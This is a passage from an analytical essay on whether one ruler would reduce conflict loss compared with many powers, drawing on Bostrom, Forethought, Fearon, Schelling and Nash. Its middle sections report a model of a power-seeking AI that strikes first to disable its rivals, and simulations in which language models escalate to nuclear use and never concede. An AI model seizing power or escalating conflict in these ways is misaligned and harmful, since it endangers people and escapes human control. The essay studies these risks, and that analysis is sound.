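# Would One Ruler Be Better Than Many? Threats, War and Waste as an Argument for Centralized Power

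## The argument and the terms it uses

Political thinkers have long asked whether a world under one ruler would be better than a world of many powers, and writers on the long-term future have taken up the question again on a much larger scale. They worry that extortion, arms races and war among many powerful actors with different values might destroy or waste much of what the future could hold. A single ruler would have no rivals to arm against, but would act on one set of values, which might be poor ones.

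Humanity could still affect about 20 billion galaxies, according to *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought. Suppose ten powers hold two billion galaxies each. If they keep the peace, each can do what it likes with its share, and they can trade when one badly wants something that another values little. They may also extort concessions from one another, or fight. Now suppose that one power holds all 20 billion. It faces no threats and builds no weapons, but whatever the other nine would have made of their shares never exists. Someone who wants the future to go as well as possible, and who does not know in advance whose values the one power would have, must weigh that peace against this loss.

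### Singletons and single controllers

The usual word for a world with one power at the top is *singleton*, which in set theory means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. Several singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

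The word "singleton" covers more than dictatorships. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a human mind that moves onto a computer, becomes superintelligent and takes over the world. A singleton does not require a government. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an "agency" in his broad sense. So would a moral code whose followers gave one another preferential treatment. Once enough people followed the code and could check that others did, it would be in everyone else's interest to join. The inhabitants of a singleton may pursue conflicting aims, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. All the examples share the ability to solve coordination problems on a global scale.

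Bostrom lists four problems of this kind that a good singleton would solve:

- Arms races, which could end in enormous destruction or extinction and which cost a great deal even when no war follows.
- A race to colonise space, in which, on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, the competitors would burn up the resources of the cosmos.
- Extreme inequality, as when one state or small group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to take most of the resources.
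- Evolutionary pressures that lead towards dystopia, which a singleton could redirect by changing what it takes to thrive.

The case for one ruler rests mostly on arms races and the race for space, which are plainly conflicts. The point about inequality fits that case less well. Bostrom grants that the group with the decisive lead might itself become the singleton, and he hopes that a singleton set up beforehand would share the benefits more fairly. That is a reason to prefer some singletons to others, but it doesn't support handing everything to whichever group gets ahead first.

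The first danger Bostrom lists is that a singleton may turn out bad. States can turn bad too, but a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation: "All the eggs are in one basket." A world of many states also has ways of limiting the damage from one ruinous regime. Its competitors may overtake it or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may spread to it, and the example of better-run societies may inspire reform or revolution. The inhabitants of a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, and with good enough surveillance and mind control the singleton might last forever. Bostrom also lists the expense of extra layers of bureaucracy, and the costs and risks of creating a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power.

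The argument for one ruler concerns only *single controllers*, meaning singletons whose decisions express the values of one person, one small group or one AI. The democratic republic and the shared moral code are singletons but not single controllers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a case where the kind of singleton depends on who runs one project. The first organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might pull so far ahead that it became a de facto world government. If a company built the system and made it answer to the chief executive, the result would likely be autocracy. If a coalition of democracies built it and divided the votes among themselves, the same technical lead could produce a singleton that represented hundreds of millions of people. Most of what Bostrom says in favour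 of singletons applies to both the company and the coalition, so evidence that a common authority keeps the peace does not by itself support choosing a single controller.

### Measuring what conflict destroys

A *multipolar world* is one with several actors powerful enough that none can dictate to the others. Writers on AI sometimes use the phrase more loosely. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. A world under Bostrom's shared moral code might meet that definition and still be a singleton.

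A *power holder* is a person or agent with a real share of control over how people use the future's resources. Ten states may have ten power holders if each has a dictator, or hundreds of millions if they are democracies in which votes count. Breadth of values depends on how many power holders there are and how much they differ, so the number of states is a poor guide to it.

*Attainable value* is the value of the best future that anyone could reach, and other futures are measured as a percentage of it. Forethought's version of the scale sets extinction at 0 and a "best feasible" future at 1, where best feasible means at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things might go. Values in between are defined by gambles, so a future has a value of 50% if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A future above 50% is "mostly great", and one above 90%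 is "near-best". The scale always depends on a moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill usually mean the correct one, but a reader who doubts that one exists can substitute the values they would hold after long reflection.

*Conflict loss* is the share of attainable value that threats, arming, racing and war destroy or waste. It includes galaxies that racing settlers burn up and everything that goes into weapons. Resources that change hands under a threat are not destroyed, although the victim can no longer use them to pursue its values. The loss can exceed 100%, because a party that carries out a threat may deliberately create things that are worse than nothing. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill accepts that threats could push the value of the whole future below zero if nobody prevents them.

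### Why it matters how many values count

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that only a narrow range of values would lead to a near-best future. If almost any decent set of values did, it would matter little whose values prevailed. They imagine a hundred billion people living at any one time, all free and wonderfully happy, with war replaced by bargaining, and think that even this could fall far short of the best future. On *linear values*, for which twice the resources produce twice the value without limit, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would reach only one 20-billionth of attainable value. A society of any size can also go wrong, for instance by mistreating digital minds or by mistaking what makes a life go well.

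Forethought uses a toy model to show how such errors compound. The value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, but the product averages one half to the fifth power, about 3%, and three quarters of futures score below 3.4%. Multiplying the factors is an assumption. Some views also make the target wide, chiefly those that put a low ceiling on how much good humanity can do and let goods cancel bads before applying it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible, but anyone who holds one has much less to fear from a ruler with ordinary decent values.

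In the sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with the view that nearly everyone would hit a narrow target given time and good advice. If that view were right, one ruler would do about as well as a billion, and the paper mentions that a surprising number of early readers believed even a global dictator would hit the target. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if there are moral truths, they may be so alien that people who learned them would not care to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to end up with the same values. They think the most likely route to a near-best future is that a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, comes to hold good values and then trades with the rest.

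The philosopher Toby Ord called this kind of exchange "moral trade" in *Moral Trade* (2015). After such a trade, both parties feel that the world is a better place, or that they have better met their moral obligations. Suppose Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better as a result. In Forethought's cosmic version, a majority wants a pleasant common-sense utopia, and a minority of total utilitarians wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes all the other galaxies, and both get almost everything they hoped for. The bargain works because the majority has little use for distant galaxies. When both sides have linear values and want the same galaxies for different ends, there is usually much less to gain from trade.

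Moral trade needs parties with different values, but such parties can also threaten what the others care about. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that threats could undermine their optimism about trade because, on views that weigh bads more heavily than goods, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small fraction of resources. They also list concentration of power among the obstacles, since a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. Their work therefore gives reasons both for and against a multipolar world. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10% of what it could be. It is far from obvious whether conflict or bad values would account for more of the shortfall.

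### The four premises

The case for a single controller rests on four premises:

1. In a multipolar world, the actors would lose a large share of attainable value to conflict.
2. A single controller would avoid most of that loss.
3. The saving is worth more than what the future loses when a single controller's narrower values replace the values of many.
4. The move from many powers to one controller does not itself cause the losses that it is supposed to prevent.

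If all four hold, the future has a higher expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) when one controller takes charge than when power stays divided. Whether such rule would be legitimate or just is a separate question. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, which deals with how many power holders would be best, also leaves aside the objections that extreme concentration of power is unfair and that many ways of achieving it, such as coups, are illegitimate.

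The claim about many actors is a prediction, and people dispute it. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of an online forum about a strong form of it, that multipolar worlds will "compete away" more than 90% of the net value that would otherwise survive. Paolo Bova pointed to models of AI races in which strategic behaviour destroys most future value, at least in the worst cases. Ozzie Gooen thought that halfway reasonable parties could have smart AIs negotiate for them, and another commenter objected that "will" does not mean the same as "could". These opinions don't settle the question, but the disagreement is real. War and arming leave less to divide, so anyone who expects clever parties to keep fighting needs to explain why they would not settle.

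A singleton can defeat any challenge, but it may still face challengers, and suppressing them uses resources. Subordinates may plot, and aliens may arrive. So it isn't true by definition that a single controller would avoid most of the loss. The objection is that some conflict survives under one ruler or returns in another form, and the open question is how much conflict remains.

An opponent of the third premise can grant that a single controller would bring complete peace and still object that the controller's values are wrong. Suppose ten powers would reach 60% of attainable value if they never fought, but conflict destroys nine tenths of it, leaving 6%. A controller who loses nothing to conflict still does worse if their values are worth only 5%. The controller also might not be a random draw from humanity, since many of the processes that concentrate power favour bad people. And the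 comparison leaves out singletons, such as a federation, that keep the peace while many different values retain their shares.

Objections to the last premise concern how a singleton would be created. Bostrom himself lists creating one by force, against opponents with real power, as a danger, and rivals who see it coming have reason to act early. Forethought expects that if a world government might grow out of one AGI project, countries outside the project would be more likely to steal the AI model, cut corners on safety or launch strikes. The attempt could then cause the race or war that one ruler was meant to prevent. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton can also have downsides and be risky, so the downsides of the transition have to be weighed against those of resisting it.

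## Why parties that would gain from peace still fight and arm

The case for a single controller begins with the claim that a multipolar world would lose much of its value to conflict. But war destroys things the two sides could have kept, so both would be better off reaching the same settlement without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what keeps them from doing so.

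Wars can happen because leaders are foolish, or because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon set both cases aside and looked at leaders who weigh the losses and act for the state as a whole. This is also the harder case for anyone who expects the powers of the far future to be careful and well advised. He also didn't accept the standard answer that states fight because no higher authority prevents it. The lack of such an authority explains how war is possible, but not why two governments would choose an outcome that is worse for both than some deal they could have made.

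### The deals that both sides prefer to war

If A and B fight over a territory worth 100, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the fighting destroys 10 of value for each side, whoever wins. War is then worth 50 to A (0.6 × 100 − 10) and 30 to B (0.4 × 100 − 10). Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. In general, the range of A's share that both prefer runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *a* and *b* are the values war destroys for A and B, as shares of the prize. The width of this range, *a* + *b*, is the total that war would waste.

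The result requires that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither likes gambling. Fearon doubts that many leaders, except possibly Hitler, have wanted to stake their countries on a coin toss. Someone with linear values meets the second condition, because they are indifferent between half the galaxies for certain and an even chance of all of them. But the costs of war matter in proportion to what is at stake. A war that would be ruinous over a border village might cost each side only a hundredth of the prize if the prize were a galaxy. The deals that both sides prefer to war would then span only two percent of the prize, and a small error could make the two sides miss that range.

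### Private information and bluffing

Two sides that disagree about their chances of winning may see no range of settlements that both prefer to war. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B puts its own at 0.7. A will accept no less than 50 and B no less than 60, but there is only 100 to share. Fearon argues that rational parties can disagree like this only if each knows something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its troops. They would gain by pooling what they know, so their failure to do so needs explaining.

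Each side also wants a good deal, and may risk war to get one. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100 and agree that A would win a war with probability 0.6. A does not know B's cost of war, but thinks there is a 60% chance that it is 30 and a 40% chance that it is 10. B will accept a demand for 70 in either case, but will accept a demand for 90 only if its cost is 30. Otherwise B fights, and war is worth 50 to A. Demanding 90 therefore brings A 74 on average (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50), which is more than 70, so A demands 90 and runs a 40% risk of war. Asking B about its cost would not help, because B would claim a low cost even if it had a high one.

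Statements alone therefore convey little, and the signals that do carry information are those that a less determined state would be afraid to send. Mobilising an army is one such signal, partly because it might start the war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The same problem arises with military strength, as in the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply told them about the improvement, and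 explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

A state may also fight to impress third parties, because giving way in one dispute can invite demands from other states that see it concede. In a world of ten powers, eight others can see one power concede to another. People sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

Knowing these conditions is not enough to predict how often war will happen. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that they are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Estimating conflict loss therefore requires knowing how often bargaining fails as well as how it can fail.

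### Promises that nobody can enforce

Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information is a poor explanation for long wars, because fighting tends to reveal who is stronger. Fearon's second explanation applies even when neither side has private information. Both sides may want a deal and still fail to get one because at least one of them would have a reason to break it later.

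Suppose A and B will divide a prize of 100 this year and another next year, and whoever wins a war this year takes both. A would win a war now with probability 0.3, but it is growing fast, and next year its chance will be 0.9. War still costs each side 10. Fighting now is worth 130 to B (0.7 × 200 − 10) and 50 to A. If B waits, A can give it all of this year's prize, but next year A can claim the whole prize, because a war would then be worth nothing to B (0.1 × 100 − 10). B can therefore expect at most 100 from peace, so it attacks. A could promise B another 35 from next year's prize, which would leave both better off than war, but B has no reason to believe that A would keep that promise.

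This is a *preventive war*, and Fearon's version, with infinitely many periods, gives the same result. B fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it expects no attack next year. Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the region's oil could have driven a hard bargain with a country that relied on that oil. He also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

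An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. In the first example, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if B does. A now needs at least 65 to leave B alone, but B will leave A alone only if A gets no more than 55, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often sufficient by itself to cause a war, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before 1914. But it leaves less room for a deal when there are other obstacles to agreement.

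Powell argues that the two problems are the same. In both, power shifts quickly and by a large amount, and the side about to become weaker cannot get a believable promise from the side about to become stronger. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that a first-strike advantage fits this pattern because a state that holds back lets its opponent strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Bargaining over a source of strength, such as a fortress, also fits because whoever gives up the fortress loses some ability to resist the next demand.

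Fearon's third explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided. The immediate quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing of the three because states can pay one another, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have for construction contracts. Powell counts disputes over indivisible prizes as commitment problems too. Both sides would do better with a lottery that had the same odds as the war, but the loser might reject the result and fight anyway. Galaxies are much easier to divide than a throne, so sudden shifts of power look like the greater danger in a multipolar future.

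An outside enforcer would solve the problem in all these cases. It would need enough power to punish broken promises, which is much less than it would need to control how everyone uses their share.

### Arms races

States can also spend heavily on weapons while at peace. In the *security dilemma*, steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning a war and peacefully divide a prize of 100, each getting a share equal to its chance of winning. Each can spend 15 on weapons. If only one does so, its chance rises to 0.8, and it ends up with 65 while the other gets 20. If both do, the odds are even again and each is left with 35. If neither does, each keeps 50. Each state does better by arming whatever the other does (65 beats 50, and 35 beats 20), so both arm and spend 30% of the prize on weapons, even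 though they never fight.

The expense of arming can become a reason for war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, list the cost of peace, or "guns vs. butter", among the rationalist theories of war. If a war costs each side 10 and ends the need to arm, it is cheaper than four years of peace in which each side spends 3 a year on weapons.

A race to build a dangerous technology wastes value in another way, because being careful slows a developer down. Suppose two developers compete, and whoever finishes first gets 100 and the other gets nothing. They are equally likely to win if both are careful or both hurry, but one that hurries alone is sure to finish first. The chance of a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone is 5% if both are careful and 20% if either hurries. Two careful developers can therefore expect 47.5 each, while one that hurries alone can expect 80 and leaves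 its careful rival with nothing. Each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and expect 40 each, which is less than if both had been careful.

This result depends on how much worse it is to come second. If the winner got 55 and the loser 45, hurrying alone would bring only 44, so two careful parties would stay careful. Each would still hurry if it expected the other to, because hurrying would then bring 40 and being careful 36, so they would need a way to check on each other. They would also need to trust the winner to hand over the loser's 45, which is the same kind of promise that B could not believe when A was about to become stronger.

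### Would very capable AI remove these causes?

Very capable AI might remedy each cause. An AI inspector that both sides trusted could examine their forces and report the odds of victory without revealing their war plans. Negotiation would take little effort, and AI agents could search thousands of side payments for a deal that both sides prefer to war. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that leaders could also use AI to study where escalation tends to get out of control and where they can contain it.

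Enforceable promises would help most. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs, describes how an AI might deploy subagents that must follow instructions outsiders can audit. The AI could then commit to cooperate if and only if the other side had made the same commitment. In the two-year example, A could build an agent now that would hand over 35 to B next year, even if A no longer wanted it to, and B would have no reason to attack.

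These remedies would have to be in place before the crises that call for them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that nobody has a way to verify whether an advanced AI model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, so nobody could realistically enforce an arms-control agreement on such models. Auditing one AI also reveals nothing about a second one in a hidden data centre. Fast progress in AI makes shifts of power larger and more sudden, the condition Powell identifies as dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's analysis to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state achieves it, mainly because of commitment problems.

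The leader in such a race might be tempted to attack as well. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a power-seeking AI that can permanently disable its rivals if it attacks before they have a defence. The attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the AI's lead plus the time its nearest rival needs to prepare a defence. With a lead of 20 days, an attack that takes 30 days to prepare succeeds against a defence that takes 15. A long enough lead therefore gives a first-strike advantage even when defence is quicker to prepare than attack.

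Better ways of making commitments could also cause new conflicts. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that want the same resource. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they can check, which would commit them to taking 120% of the resource between them. Each could try to prevent this by promising to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an AI that is known to back down invites its rival to demand more, so each may decide to make its demand unconditional.

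In Fearon's illustration, two parties with even odds of winning a war dispute a prize of 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, so war is worth 30 to each. An AI that sees its rival committed to 60 does best to take the remaining 40, so committing first is an advantage. If they would split the prize evenly when neither commits, committing to 60 is the better choice whenever the chance that the other has already done so is below one half. If each commits with a probability of one half, they go to war in a quarter of cases and together lose a tenth of the prize on average, even though neither has made a mistake in its reasoning.

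This is a *commitment race*. Each party gains by committing before the others do, so it may commit early, when it knows least about what they want and have already done. Greater intelligence may not help much, since careful thought takes time and the advantage goes to whoever commits first. Instant verification would help, because the slower AI would see the other's demand and settle for 40. The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on another remedy, safe Pareto improvements, which would make clashes less destructive without changing what each side demands.

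### What AI models do in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, behaved when running imaginary states. All five tended to escalate, and most made occasional sudden jumps to violence or nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate tournament with later models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the Cold War rivals. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The action did not have to match the announcement.

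In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% reached the level of threats to destroy cities. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions or withdrawals, but no model ever chose one. The most accommodating move any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline and lost to both other models, but when there was a deadline it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches.

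The rules explain part of this. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, so aggression won games. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and the models could not make binding agreements. Fearon's puzzle hardly arises in such a game, because the players cannot split the savings from avoiding a war. Some briefings also encouraged violence, and one warned that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, another LessWrong post, criticises the random accidents that Payne built into the game, which could only make a move more aggressive and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The post also counts by move instead of by game, and finds that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its moves.

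Panda and Reddie (2026) raise a broader objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They write that games between language models provide data about language models, and little about how people would behave in a crisis. This objection matters less for the case for a single controller, since the powers of the future may well be AIs. Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because their training texts contain a great deal about threats and resolve and little about backing down. If so, different training might change the behaviour. Tournaments like Payne's can show how a particular model responds to particular incentives, but not the amount that more capable AIs would waste if they could inspect one another and sign enforceable contracts.

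In a much larger test, models recommended nuclear weapons far less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) presented eight models with many variations of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22%, depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, but in this one each answer was a single piece of advice, and the model had no opponent to beat.

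The models' advice was unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. The models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that all eight newer models tested escalated more after prompts that primed them with coercion. In a small sample of arms control questions, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options. All 14 answers that did so proposed conditional cooperation, which is a sensible response to a commitment problem.

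*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) bears more directly on whether many powers fight more than a few. Four language models played 320 games under four sets of rules. War broke out in 65% of the baseline games, 81.3% of those with more actors, 42.5% of those where players could communicate, and all of those where players knew the game would last exactly ten periods. Adding actors made war more common, consistent with the argument for a single controller, but communication reduced it by more than the extra actors increased it. The choice of model made a larger difference than either. GPT-5 went to war in 96.3% of its games, while the other three models averaged about 64%.

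## Extortion and threats that are carried out

A power can lose a great deal to its rivals without a war or an arms race, because a rival that can hurt it can demand concessions for holding back. Moral trade makes this extortion easier in one respect, because to find good bargains the parties have to learn what the others care about, and therefore what they would hate. How much of the future's value threats would destroy depends on how often someone carries one out and how heavily the harm counts.

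### Threats, offers and warnings

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling reserves the word "threat" for a statement that one will do something one has no wish to do, even after the other side refuses, though people often use the word for any unwelcome statement of intent. A country that promises to fight if attacked is only describing its own incentives, since it would want to fight in that case anyway. Schelling's definition does cover massive retaliation threatened over a small encroachment, or a costly strike threatened over a few cents in wages. The threatener may still have a reason to bind itself to act, because a threat that the other side believes wins the concession without having to be carried out.

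A *threat* in this sense is a commitment, made to win a concession, to do something that the target dislikes and that the threatener would not otherwise want to do. An offer promises something the target would like, and a warning describes what would happen anyway. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, an ethical analysis, adds that a threat commits the speaker, like a promise, and directs the hearer, like an order. Moving troops up to a border can convey a threat without words.

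The same sentence can be a threat or a warning. In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Henry Ian Schiller imagines someone telling another person not to come closer or they will get zapped. This may be a threat, or it may be a warning from someone whose sweater is full of static electricity. In another case, a friend who has lost a vote over which film to see announces that he is going home. He is threatening the others if he would rather see either film than go home and hopes they will give in, but not if he has just remembered that he left the oven on.

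A state can deter invaders by warning that it will defend its territory, which it would do anyway, or deter raiders by threatening to answer a minor raid with nuclear weapons. Neither is extortion if the state only keeps what it already has.

### Worse off than what?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that threats and offers have the same structure, in which one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does a certain thing. Distinguishing them by whether they make the target worse or better off requires a baseline to compare with. "Your money or your life" is robbery in a back alley, but from a pharmaceutical company it might be a life-saving offer.

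The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed telling threats from offers by comparing them with the normal or expected course of events. Kiener's *Coercion* explains that this could mean what usually happens or what morality requires. In Nozick's own example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick chose to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

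Both baselines have problems. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. The moral baseline handles that case better, but it is hard to use between powers with different values, because they may not agree on what they owe one another.

The definition above uses neither, and instead compares what the threatener proposes with what it would do if it had nothing to gain from the target's response. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching television, and Smith proposes to stop for a fee. The philosopher Michael Gorr would call this coercive. Under the definition used here, Smith is making an offer if he watches because he enjoys it, but a threat if he bought the television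 to annoy Jones into paying.

By this test, the slave owner is not making a threat, because he would have beaten the slave anyway. This odd result would be a serious flaw in a theory of coercion, but it matters less for measuring conflict loss. The beatings come from the owner's cruelty, and a single controller with the same character might inflict them too. The losses that count against a multipolar world are those that occur only because someone hoped to win a concession.

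Two difficulties remain. The first is that a party can change what it wants. Forethought notes that some groups could modify themselves to produce things that others regard as bad unless those others pay. Someone who has made herself enjoy cruelty can truthfully say that she would be cruel anyway, so the test has to look at what she wanted before the change, which outsiders may be unable to check. The second difficulty arises in ordinary haggling. If A commits to fight unless it gets 60% of a prize, though it would rather take 40% than fight, A is making a threat. B is also making a threat if it commits to fight unless it gets half. Condemning A's commitment while excusing B's requires a view about what a fair share would be.

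### How the power to harm shifts a bargain

A threat can change who gets what even if nobody carries it out. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, the mathematician John Nash (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cases where the parties can threaten each other. In the earlier theory, what each party would get without a deal is fixed. When the parties can transfer value one for one, each receives that fixed amount plus half of whatever the deal adds. In the 1953 version, each party first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, and is bound by that choice.

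Suppose Alice and Bob can produce 100 together but only 30 each if they work alone. A deal adds 40, which they split equally, so each gets 50. Now suppose Alice can spend 5 to destroy 25 of what Bob would have, and she commits to doing so unless they agree. Without a deal, she would now have 25 and Bob would have 5. A deal therefore adds 70, and splitting that equally gives Alice 60 and Bob 40. Alice has gained 10 without destroying anything. Her gain is half the difference between what Bob would lose and what she would spend if she carried out the threat.

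If Bob can make the same threat, failing to agree would leave both of them with nothing, so they are back to 50 each. But together they would now lose 100 if they failed to agree, up from 40. An observer who looked only at the final split would not see the threats or how much more the two stood to lose.

In Nash's theory, a threat pays only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling disagreed, because a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one may succeed if the other driver believes the threat. They assume different kinds of bargaining. Nash's parties share the benefits of agreement. If Alice could instead make one final demand, Bob would accept anything above the 5 he would get by refusing, and she could take almost 95. Threats are therefore more dangerous when one side can commit to a demand that the other can only accept or reject.

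### Alice, Bob and the animals

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider extortion between people who disagree morally. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, he loses what he could have done with the resources. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

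Suppose Alice and Bob control ten galaxies each and have nothing to trade. Alice can threaten to give up one of her galaxies and fill it with mistreated animals. If Bob thinks this would be as bad as losing five galaxies, Nash's theory predicts that he will give her two, which is half the difference between his loss of five and her loss of one. If he thinks it would only be as bad as losing one galaxy, the threat gains her nothing. The more heavily people weigh suffering against happiness, the more others can take from them by threatening to cause suffering.

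Alice could also threaten to destroy things that Bob loves, or to withhold something good that she could easily produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these threats, because causing a specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources. They add that the law today offers far fewer remedies against someone who refuses to do a large amount of good.

When someone carries out a threat, the result is something that the target hates and the threatener never wanted either. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries most about this outcome. Its *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) treats extortion and escalating conflict as important ways agents might cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and it suggests giving potential targets a harmless goal for threateners to aim at.

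When the target pays, nothing is destroyed, but galaxies pass to people with different values. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that these transfers would tend to go against people with the correct moral view, who may be less likely to threaten others. Those people could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Without that tendency, someone who has no idea whose values are right might expect extortion to do no harm on average.

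Good people might be at a disadvantage when it comes to extortion. To threaten credibly, they would have to bind themselves to do something they regard as terrible if the target refused. Targets might doubt that they would go through with it, and so be more likely to refuse. Good people may also be more exposed to threats, since someone who cares about every animal or digital mind has many more things for others to threaten than someone who cares only about their own estate. None of this is certain, because a person who thinks only about consequences might decide that a small risk of doing harm is worth a few more galaxies for a good cause, and people with a reputation for fairness may gain more from trade than they lose to threats.

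The effect could be large if value is linear in resources. Suppose people with the right values start with 10% of all galaxies, and what everyone else does is worth nothing by those values. If extorters take three quarters of those galaxies, the value of the future falls from 10% of what was attainable to 2.5%.

Potential victims can also spend resources on guarding themselves. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, trucks with signs explaining that the driver cannot turn off the alarm, and police forces that rotate their officers or pair them at random to protect them from bribes and threats. These defenses take few resources, but others require victims to give up more. A kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he cannot reach the family, and a negotiator who may discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars is safe from threats about other tariffs. However, someone who cannot receive a threat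 cannot receive an offer by the same channel. If Bob hides what he cares about and refuses to talk to strangers, he is safer from Alice but gives up many of the moral trades that make a world of many powers attractive.

### Why a little harm can matter so much or so little

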